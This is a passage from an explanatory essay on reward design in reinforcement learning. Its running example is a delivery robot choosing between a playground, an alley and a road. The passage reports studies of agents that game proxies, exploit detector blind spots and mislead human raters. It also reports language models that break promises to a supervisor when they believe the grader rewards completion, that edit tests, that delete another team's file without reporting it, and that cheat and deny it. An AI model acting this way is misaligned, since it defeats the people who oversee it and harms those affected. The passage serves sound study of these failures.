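The courier's original reward counted only delivery and left out the children. A similar omission has a measurable effect in Craftax, a simulated world where cows, bats and snails are easy food. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* found that an agent with only the game's own reward killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of episodes, although it could have grown plants instead. The agent also cut about five units of wood per episode beyond the eight the researchers allowed. Killing was a quick way to eat, and the harm to the animal did not lower the score, although the reward did not favour cruelty or waste as such.

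Even a small omission from a reward can do great damage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on rewards that cover only some of the features that matter. If gaining more of those features means giving up more and more of the rest, optimising the reward can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad, because the reward does not penalise losses in the features it omits.

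### A measure that parts from its target

A reward can also target the right goal but measure it badly, in which case the measure is called a proxy. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Often the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward drops suddenly while the proxy keeps rising, so a builder who watches only the early part of training won't see the problem.

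This failure is known as reward hacking or reward gaming, and Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of when it can happen. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In that case, switching from π′ to π raises the score and makes the outcome worse.

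In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, a designer may leave out details as long as together they matter less than any single detail that stays in.

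Almost no proxy is safe once the agent may also choose at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all such policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Suppose the courier's true reward subtracts 6 for a trip through the playground, so the true values are 4 for the playground, 7.8 for the alley and 8 for the road. A cautious designer subtracts 12 instead, which gives −2, 6.6 and 8. Both rewards put the three routes in the same order, but they disagree about a courier that takes the playground on one delivery in ten and the road on the others. Its true value is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6, which is worse than the alley's 7.8. Its proxy value is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 8 = 7.0, which is better than the alley's 6.6. The rewards are therefore hackable, because switching from the alley to this mixture raises the proxy value and lowers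 the true one.

Yet this designer's proxy was not a foolish choice, because the road is the best policy under both the proxy and the true reward. A proxy is hackable if some change in policy would raise the proxy score but lower the true reward, even if training never ends at such a policy. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict definition because deep reinforcement learning can't be relied on to find the best policy, and knowing that the best policy is safe is little use if training stops short of it.

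*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a standard which nearly every proxy fails is too restrictive. The standard also does not distinguish a flawed measure from a reward that was never a sensible measure, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The paper instead counts something as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward, and calls the result hacking only if the true reward ends up below some threshold. The strict definition gives a reason to distrust any proxy before training, while the looser one is better for judging afterwards whether something went wrong. Optimising a proxy often does go wrong. In an earlier experiment that Skalse and colleagues describe, optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

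### A faulty violation detector

Suppose the builder now subtracts a penalty of 6 for each trip through the playground. A program has to detect these trips, and the agent learns from the program's reports rather than from the trips themselves. The table gives the value of each route under four detectors.

| Detector | Playground | Alley | Road | Route the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4 | 7.8 | 8 | Road |
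| Misses half of all violations, at random | 7 | 8.4 | 8 | Alley |
| Misses every entry from the alley | 4 | 9 | 8 | Alley |
| Gives a false alarm on one road trip in 20 | 4 | 7.8 | 7.7 | Alley |

A detector that misses half of all violations cuts the average penalty per violation from 6 to 3. The playground is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the alley 9 − 0.2 × 3 = 8.4, so the courier takes the alley and drives among children on about 20 deliveries in 100. The detector has to catch more than five violations in six for a penalty of 6 to keep the courier on the road. If the misses are random, the builder could instead make up for them by raising the penalty above 10.

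Raising the penalty does not make up for a blind spot in the detector. If the camera does not cover the gate at the end of the alley, the courier is never penalised for going that way, so it settles on the alley. The detector then logs no violations, because all the remaining ones happen out of its view. Training pushes agents towards such gaps, and an agent that explores widely may find one before any tester does. False alarms also do harm, and in this example false alarms on more than one road trip in 30 are enough to make the courier abandon the road, which is the harmless route.

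Craftax has its own flags for killing creatures, but they record only the first kill of each type in an episode, so an agent that killed ten cows would look the same as one that killed one. The Craftax researchers therefore wrote a detector that compares the state of the creatures before and after each step. They checked that it registered no kills for a policy that never attacked and many for one that always attacked. The detector still misses a kill if a new creature appears in the same memory slot during that step. In a task about proportionate force, it judges by distance alone, so it counts killing a distant archer who is already shooting as an unprovoked attack.

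Even a perfect detector identifies only what the norm forbids, so an agent can still comply with the norm as written while defeating its purpose, which is called norm avoidance.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error. They train an agent, look at what it does, change the numbers and train again. The final numbers may suit the weaknesses of that learner as much as the task. A designer who tested only the courier that never explores, and so never leaves the road, would conclude that the task needs no penalty, even though the reward was unsafe from the start. A later algorithm that does explore would drive through the playground under the same reward.

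Better optimisation has produced such surprises before. In Half-Cheetah, a standard test, a simulated animal learns to run. Skalse and colleagues cite a method that discovered a cartwheel instead, which scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A reward therefore needs new tests whenever the algorithm changes, even if the reward stays the same.

### People who rate the agent

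The reward for language models has often come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model predicts raters will prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the method's faults when it was the main way of preparing language models for release.

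The choice of raters can determine what an agent does. Suppose 100 people compare a courier's trip through a playground with a trip by road. Sixty are customers who prefer the quicker trip through the playground, and forty are parents who prefer the road. The usual formula sets the difference between the two scores to the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4 in favour of the playground. A courier that maximises this score takes the playground every time, so the forty parents' objections have no effect on its route. If sixty of the raters had been parents and forty had been customers, it would always take the road.

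Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, about half were between 25 and 34 years old, and raters were selected for agreement with its researchers. They also report that 68% of Anthropic's raters were white. Studies had found ChatGPT models more politically biased after this training, but the cause was unclear, and the makeup of the raters doesn't establish it. Casper and colleagues think companies could largely fix the problems with raters by recruiting and instructing them better.

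Recruiting better raters does not help when they cannot see what the agent is doing. In one experiment, people judged flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping. In another, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In these cases, the reward measures how good the work looks. Casper and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of the method, because a model can gain approval by misleading people as well as by doing better work. The same problem would arise with the courier if raters saw only a film of the parcel arriving.

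### Environments that pay for wrongdoing

In all these cases the designer wanted good conduct and failed to reward it. Many video games reward bad conduct on purpose, as part of the story, and researchers use games to train agents. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, set out to measure this. (Their Jiminy Cricket is a set of games, unrelated to the Jiminy architecture.)

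One test environment uses 25 text adventures from the 1980s company Infocom, in which a player types commands and reads what happens. Students who had learned the games' programming language spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally relevant event. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it concerns the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. Because the marks are in the code, they cover every action an agent takes, including ones no tester thought of.

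Experts also wrote walkthroughs that reach the maximum score quickly. Of the actions on these routes that earn a reward, 17.2% are immoral. For example, one game awards points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another awards none for helping an old man. The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions, so most of the immoral actions counted here are ones a player must take to get every point. The annotators marked an action as immoral if it had a bad aspect, even one that other considerations might outweigh, so some of these actions may be justified overall. Even so, an agent trained on many games at once may carry the habit of ignoring harm into other tasks.

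The marks were for evaluation only, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the agents' moral knowledge to come from elsewhere. In their experiments, using a language model to assess the agent's possible actions reduced immoral conduct without lowering the game score.

Some of the same researchers later built MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark that Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* It has 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes, mostly about dealings between people. Labelling so much text by hand was impractical, so the researchers used language models, which they found more accurate than human annotators. The labels cover ethical violations such as deception, loss of well-being to others, and the pursuit of power. Agents showed some tension between collecting reward and behaving ethically, though steering could make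 them less harmful while keeping them competent. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. However, the problem of the faulty detector also applies here, because any systematic mistake by the labelling model affects every agent's result.

### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a language model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly for as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. It is therefore hard to tell apart from a model that does what its developers want.

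To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different stages of one training run, and trained two copies of each on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents had to include a party that disagreed with the grader because, in earlier trials with one party at a time, models inferred that everybody else wanted the same thing.

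Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's influence on questions of coding style also grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed little.

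The two copies differ only in the documents, so comparing them gives good evidence that the late version's beliefs about its grader changed whether it kept its word. The evidence that reinforcement learning produced this sensitivity is weaker, because it comes from a single run and other things about a model also change during training. Højmark and colleagues examined several of these other explanations, including longer reasoning and better recall of the documents, and found that none was sufficient. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

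The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking, or the model may not have adopted the invented beliefs, a difficulty that Højmark and colleagues warn about for any new model.

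Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a theory of why training might have this effect. Its mathematical framework describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets about ten episodes of practice, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards gets all 1,000. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

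The standard way to correct a bad proxy is to vary the training environments. For example, one agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin always was, and moving the coin during training would expose the mistake. No comparable change exposes a reward-seeker, because what the grader rewards and what earns reward are the same in every environment. The theory explains how a trait would spread under its assumptions, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular model has the trait.

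*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the reward. It uses an equation from population genetics to predict how a behaviour spreads, based on how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much better the outputs containing it score. A related equation, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Using only measurements from before training, the first equation also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would become more or less common under different rewards. This may be the most useful of these results for developers, because it could help them predict how a change in the reward will affect conduct before that conduct appears.

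### What cheating rates can tell a builder

The security startup Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test. The test measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

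OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures can help someone choose a model, but they barely explain why the models differ. The three Google models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name doesn't explain the differences. The models differ in their data, rewards and safety training all at once. A low rate might mean that the developer closed the loopholes in its training tasks, or that the model recognised a test and expected the grader to punish cheating. In the second case, a strongly reward-seeking model would have a very low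 rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents models from memorising them but not from guessing that they are being tested.

Low rates in one set of tasks also do not guarantee low rates in another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in a UK government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. This is compatible with Gray Swan's results, since even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs will cheat eventually if it is run enough times.

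*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models in four training games with deliberate flaws, such as a reward the model could tamper with or a score it gave itself. The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. Seeing teammates' work can also lead agents to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and varied what each could see of its teammates' work. When the shared record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did so after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An agent may therefore start cheating in use even though its reward has not changed, in which case repairing the reward would be the wrong remedy.

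### A reward review before training

A builder can find many of these faults before training starts. The review below uses the courier with its penalty of 6.

1. List the conduct that would score highest. For the courier this means calculating three numbers. In a larger task, the builder can train a quick trial agent in simulation and study its best-scoring episodes, and can ask colleagues how they would get the score without doing the job.

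2. Go through the list and look for harms that cost nothing. The builder should ask who else is affected by each item and whether the reward would change if they were worse off. An agent with a reward for free disk space, for instance, loses nothing by deleting another team's file.

3. Test the detector with staged violations and with innocent trips, separately for each route and entrance. The courier's detector must catch more than five in six of the entries from the alley. If it catches 17 staged entries out of 17, the builder can be about 95% confident that it does.

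4. Vary the reward and the assumptions behind it. With a perfect detector, the road beats the alley by only 8 to 7.8. If the alley is blocked on 15% of days instead of 20%, it is worth 9 − 0.15 × 6 = 8.1 and the courier switches to it. A penalty of 12 would leave far more room. The builder should also try a second learning algorithm. For a language model, it is worth measuring how common each known misbehaviour is before training and how well it scores under each candidate reward.

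5. Write down the choices. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose a document for this purpose, the Reward Report. It records what feedback the system uses, which measures of performance the designers considered, and why they thought the states, actions and rewards appropriate.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that the main risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so inspecting the finished system's outputs comes too late. Their example of a doubtful choice is rewarding a video app for viewing time, when its users presumably want something worth watching. They intend the report for regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups as well as engineers, so that outsiders can check and contest the designers' choices. It also includes the conditions under which it should be revised. The courier's report should list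 a change in the 20% blockage rate as one such condition, because if the council cleared the alley more often, the robot could return to driving among the children without any change to its code.

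## How exploration causes harm and bias

Exploration can do harm even when the reward is sound, because some trials hurt people and too few trials can leave the agent with a wrong estimate that it never corrects. Designers of ethical agents have paid little attention to these risks, and the review by Vishwanath and colleagues has no category for agents with modified exploration. Most of the relevant results come from research on fairness and on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result.

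### How agents explore

The simplest way to explore is to pick a random action with a fixed probability, ε (epsilon), and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value.

A second method is optimism about actions the agent knows little about. The agent gives each action a a score and takes the action with the highest one:

score(a) = average reward from a + c √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of choices so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried a, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. It is infinite for an untried action, so an optimistic courier is certain to try the playground.

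A third method adds an entropy bonus, weighted by τ (tau), to the return. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities, so a larger τ rewards the agent more for spreading them. The best policy then takes each route with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the route's value.

### Violations during training

With a penalty of 6 per violation, the courier values the playground at 4, the alley at 7.8 and the road at 8. It already prefers the road, but it keeps exploring. The table shows the expected violations.

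| How the courier explores | First 1,000 deliveries | Next 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Random route on 10% of deliveries | 40 | 40 |
| Random route with probability 1/√t on delivery t | 25 | 10 |
| Entropy bonus with τ = 1 | 99 | 99 |

In the first row, the courier makes 100 random choices, or about 33.3 for each route. The playground accounts for 33.3 violations and the alley for 0.2 × 33.3 = 6.7. A larger penalty would not reduce these violations, because random choices don't depend on the reward. The entropy bonus causes the most violations because the alley is worth almost as much as the road, so the courier takes the alley on about 45% of deliveries. With the entropy bonus, doubling the penalty to 12 cuts violations from 99 to about 40.

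The shrinking rate in the second row comes from *Signed Exposure* (2026), which studies how to divide attention that can harm the people who receive it. The rate shrinks slowly enough that the learner never entirely stops sampling anyone, but most of the harm happens at the start.

Testers usually switch exploration off before they evaluate a policy, so this courier would pass its test with no violations. The builder has to count violations from the first training episode and record whether each followed a random choice or a preferred one. With a fixed exploration rate of 10%, 60 violations in 1,000 deliveries would be too many to blame on chance, and something else would be wrong. The 40 violations are harmless in a simulator, but each would send the courier among children if training took place on a real street.

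### Dropping a group after bad luck

Exploring less reduces these violations but creates another danger. Suppose an agent chooses which of two groups of applicants to lend to. It is given the success rate of loans to group A, 0.5, but must estimate group B's, which is actually 0.6. It lends to B twice, then always lends to the group with the higher estimated rate.

Both loans to B fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they do, the estimate for B is 0, the agent never lends to B again, and no new result can correct the mistake. A later run of failures can have the same effect. If ties go to B, the chance that the agent ever stops lending to B is about 59%. Making the agent start with 20 loans to B reduces this to 29%, and starting with 100 reduces it to about 3.5%.

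A greedy learner always chooses the option with the best estimated reward. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) considers one that starts by trying every option once, where each try either succeeds or fails. If any option succeeds on its first try, the learner never again tries the options that failed.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out in general when this can happen. They call a false belief about the rewards a decoy if the option it ranks best is not truly the best but yields exactly the reward it predicts. "A succeeds at 0.5 and B at 0.3" is a decoy here, because a learner that believes it lends only to A and sees the success rate it expects. If a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample per option has some chance, possibly a very small one, of being stuck with it forever. Greedy learning works when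 there is no decoy. This would be the case if, for instance, the lender knew that the two rates added up to 1.1, because A's results alone would then show that B was better.

People's own curiosity can't be relied on to supply the missing trials. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of users who each make several choices, see everyone's earlier results and explore only as far as it helps themselves. With two options and a small cost per try, the group has some chance of giving up on the better option in every version of the problem, so somebody outside has to arrange further exploration.

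A low number of trials for a group is a warning sign. A 0% success rate for Group B is weak evidence about the group if it rests on only two loans. Developers should therefore log the number of trials as well as the success rate for each group, and investigate any group whose number of trials has stopped growing.

### When the policy chooses its own data

Exclusion can also start from biased records, and more data may then make it seem more justified. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. If its model wrongly predicts that group B will default and the bank rejects them, the next 10,000 repayment records will all come from group A. The model may predict these very well, but its accuracy is measured only on people who received loans.

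*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a sampling feedback loop in which low admission rates discourage a group from applying, so the group may disappear from the applicant pool. Monitoring only the admission rate could miss this, because the rate may rise if only the group's strongest members still apply.

The best evidence that exploration can counter such a loop comes from recruitment. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied a large firm that rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs alone, according to the paper's NBER slides. It compared a model trained once on past data, a model updated with the results of new interviews, and an optimistic algorithm that gave a bonus to applicants whose quality was uncertain (MIT Sloan). The optimistic algorithm selected a better and more diverse group of candidates than the firm did. Conventional models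 also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The comparison used the firm's records, which cannot show how rejected applicants would have done at interview, so it is weaker evidence than a live trial.

Random exploration did less to reduce disparities in the simulations reported in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026). The simulated lender made decisions over ten quarters about artificial applicants, so the researchers knew who would have repaid. Three ways of granting extra loans to borderline applicants gave very similar results. With moderate bias in the past data, a fourth method reduced disparities much more without lowering profit. It trained the model using the predicted gains and losses from applicants it refused as well as from those it accepted. The term this adds to the training objective contains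 only the model's predictions, not new outcomes, so it is unclear how far the result would apply to a real bank. Lee and colleagues do not claim that it holds generally.

To detect a self-confirming error, a builder needs outcomes that the policy would not have collected. The bank could accept a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and compare their repayments with the model's predictions. It should also count applications per group. A bias test before release is not enough, because the system's later behaviour depends on the feedback it receives.

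### More search finds more loopholes

Exploration also leads agents to faults in their reward. Suppose each episode has one chance in 100,000 of stumbling on a fault, such as the blind spot of the camera that reports violations. The chance of finding it within n episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

The fault has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a trial run of 10,000 episodes, and over a 99.99% chance in a full run of a million. If it doesn't appear in the trial, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than 3 in 10,000 episodes. At that rate, it would occur about 300 times in the full run.

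Exploring less would only delay the discovery. It makes more sense to keep reviewing the best-scoring episodes throughout the full run, not just in the trial. Sudden jumps in return are also worth reviewing, since they may reflect a real improvement or a new way to exploit the reward.

### Who bears the cost

Exploration sacrifices somebody's interests now to improve decisions later, and the person harmed is often not the one who benefits. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) applied three principles of research ethics to systems that run experiments on their own: respect for people's autonomy, minimal risk to users, and a fair distribution of that risk. They thought this was urgent because such systems were entering transport and healthcare, which many people cannot easily avoid.

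Exploration is hard to distribute fairly. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a navigation system that does not know which of two bridges is quicker. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the remaining 5% can use either. Only one user in 400 has a choice, so all the exploration falls on these people.

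An optimistic system that serves everybody soon has plenty of data on the top bridge from the majority's trips, so it sends users who can take either bridge to the bottom one to collect more data there. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send those users to the top one. So when the top bridge is quicker, the majority's presence makes the minority worse off, even though it gives the system more data.

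The formal result is about regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. The two bridges differ in value by 1/√T, where T is the number of users. If the top bridge is better, the minority's expected regret under LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, stays below a constant when the system serves the minority alone but grows at least in proportion to √T when it serves everyone. If the bottom bridge is better, the two cases swap. Raghavan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always keep the minority's regret close to the lower of these two levels, because the difference between the bridges is too small to detect in time.

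The losses are tiny. With a million users, about 2,500 have a choice and each wrong choice loses 0.001 units, so the minority loses at most about 2.5 units in total. The theorem still matters because it shows that more data can do harm. Raghavan and colleagues also showed that if users' circumstances vary enough at random, a greedy learner does almost as well as any other and the harm to the minority nearly vanishes. Slivkins and colleagues later showed that greedy learning can still fail when this variation is limited.

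*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) proves that any policy that minimises total regret puts the burden of exploration on the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible. It proposes dividing the burden based on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains and reduces total reward only slightly. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) instead minimises the regret of the worst-off group. Its algorithm shares results between groups and assigns less exploration to groups for which the uncertain options look much worse than what they already have. Sharing helps most when many groups can try the same options, and doesn't help when they have none in common.

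People who use a system repeatedly can take turns going first, though this doesn't help someone who uses it only once, such as a one-time job applicant. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) gives an example in which the first user each day tries an option and the second benefits from the result, so their expected rewards are 1/2 and 5/8. If the same person always went first, that person's expected total reward would be 125 units lower after 1,000 days. With a random order, the gap grows only with the square root of the number of days. If the system can influence the order, the gap stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of days.

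Turn-taking also doesn't settle whether the experiment is acceptable. Gilbert and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on people involves human experimentation, and that technology companies aren't held to any established ethical standard for it. In *Experiments and Consent*, jefftk responds to a similar complaint about self-driving cars by saying that consent is not customary outside medicine and academia. The delivery company UPS, for example, tested routes that avoid left turns.

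The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015) goes further and argues that an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing an untested choice on everyone. People object to the experiment but overlook the risk in the untested choice, a mistake it calls the "A/B illusion". This is a strong argument against the lender that drops group B after two loans, because the lender's policy is untested too. But the argument applies only when nobody knows which option is better and both are acceptable. The residents already know what is wrong with driving through the playground, so a courier that tries it at random endangers children without learning anything the residents need to know.

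### What safer exploration costs

A simulator is the obvious place for a courier to learn, because exploration there harms no one and trials are almost unlimited. However, the agent learns about the simulator rather than the real world. A programmer can model a playground fence fairly accurately, but group B's repayment rate in a simulated bank is whatever the programmer enters. If that number comes from the bank's old records, the simulation reproduces the bank's past exclusion of group B.

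Logged data has a similar weakness. An agent that learns only from past decisions doesn't experiment on anyone, but it can't learn about actions missing from the log. This is mostly an advantage for the courier, which doesn't need to learn how quick the route through the playground is, but it leaves the lender's main problem unsolved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) trains a second model to predict the missing outcomes and accounts for that model's uncertainty. In three partly artificial environments, the results were close to those of an agent that saw every outcome. However, the algorithm still learns by making decisions. The paper leaves a version that uses only historical data to future work, and notes that learning on live cases may be infeasible when the stakes are high.

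Cautious exploration limits which risks the agent takes and how often. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) let a lender accept some applicants below its usual threshold, but none below a second, lower one. They proved that this corrects biased estimates when the score distributions have a single peak. The lender can also offer a small loan first. It then loses less if the borrower defaults, but it also learns less, because somebody who repays a small loan may still default on a large one, so the bias takes longer to correct. A cautious courier would leave the playground out of its random choices, for example by using a shield. With an exploration rate of 10%, the expected number of violations in 1,000 deliveries would then be 10, all from the alley.

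Exploring by accepting applicants at random is easier to defend than exploring by refusing them at random. An applicant who gets an unexpected loan usually benefits, while one refused at random has a grievance and perhaps a legal claim. Lee and colleagues warn that random decisions may treat two similar people differently, which could breach European non-discrimination law even if the policy is fairer to groups in the long run.

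A fairness constraint can slow learning drastically. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) requires that the agent never choose one action with higher probability than another unless its long-term value is higher. While the agent is unsure which action is better, it must choose them with equal probability, so it can't explore optimistically by favouring actions that might turn out to be better.

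A chain of states illustrates how a fairness constraint can slow learning. In each state, one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent can't tell whether going forward is worthwhile until it reaches the last state. An ordinary agent can go straight to the end, but a fair one has to choose at random until it gets there. With 20 states, it needs 19 forward moves in a row, which takes about a million steps on average, and this time grows exponentially with the number of states. If the constraint only forbids favouring a substantially worse action, the time still grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent must plan, but not with the number of states.

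Jabbari and colleagues defend applying the rule to every decision, because forgiving unfairness during training could badly mistreat the people the agent trains on. That is a good reason when the actions stand for groups of people. But on the courier's routes, the same rule would force an unsure courier to use the playground as often as the road, causing 40 violations in every 100 deliveries. A builder should apply the rule only to choices between people, after removing forbidden actions.

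Requiring consent reduces the data available to the agent, and the remaining data may be unrepresentative because volunteers differ from everyone else. Proper consent is also hard to obtain. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* finds that unregulated consumer apps offer practically no meaningful way to opt out. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency most in social-media experiments, a larger share than for any other factor, so telling people about an experiment at least meets a common demand. But the children in the playground don't use the delivery service and haven't agreed to anything. The builder could hire adult volunteers to walk around the robot on a closed site, but adults who know that a robot is coming behave differently from children chasing a ball.

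## Adding the ethical requirement to the reward

In the earlier examples, the courier lost 6 units of reward for each trip through the playground. That penalty kept it on the road, but a builder needs to know why 6 is enough and 4 is not. Let w be the penalty weight, the amount subtracted for each violation. The playground is then worth 10 − w, the alley 9 − 0.2w and the road 8.

| Penalty weight | Best route | Violations in 100 deliveries |
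|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Playground | 100 |
| 1.25 to 5 | Alley | 20 |
| Above 5 | Road | 0 |

The number of violations falls in steps as the weight w increases, which can mislead a builder who tunes w by hand. Raising w from 1 to 2 removes four violations in five, but the courier still doesn't comply. Raising it from 2 to 4 changes nothing, so the builder may think the last 20 violations are unavoidable, although a weight of 5.1 would remove them all.

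To rule out a route, the weight must exceed the route's extra return over the road divided by its expected number of violations. This is 2/1 = 2 for the playground and 1/0.2 = 5 for the alley, so the less dangerous route needs the heavier penalty. If the alley were blocked on only one day in 100, the weight would have to exceed 100. Even then, the courier would take 100 trips down the alley, on average, to incur its first penalty.

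### Calculating the weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, replace tuning with a calculation they call ethical embedding. They begin with separate rewards. The individual reward R₀ is for the task, the normative reward R_N is negative when the agent violates a norm, and the evaluative reward R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. A policy counts as ethical only if no other policy does better on either R_N or R_E, so good deeds can't make up for violations. The ethical policies with the highest task return are called ethical-optimal. The aim is to find a weight w for which every optimal policy under the single reward

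R₀ + w (R_N + R_E)

is ethical-optimal. For the courier, let R_N be −1 for each violation and R_E be 0 throughout.

1. Describe each policy by two numbers, its expected task return and its expected ethical reward. The playground is (10, −1), the alley (9, −0.2) and the road (8, 0).

2. Keep only the policies that are best for some positive weight. These form the convex hull, the outer edge of the set when the pairs are plotted as points. All three routes are on it. A slower path through the playground with a return of 7 would not be, because the direct one is always better.

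3. Take the policy on the hull with the highest ethical value, here the road, and the runner-up, here the alley.

4. Find the weight at which these two are equally good. Solving 8 = 9 − 0.2w gives w = 5, and any larger weight will do.

A weight just above the threshold is usually preferred. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the aim is to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible.

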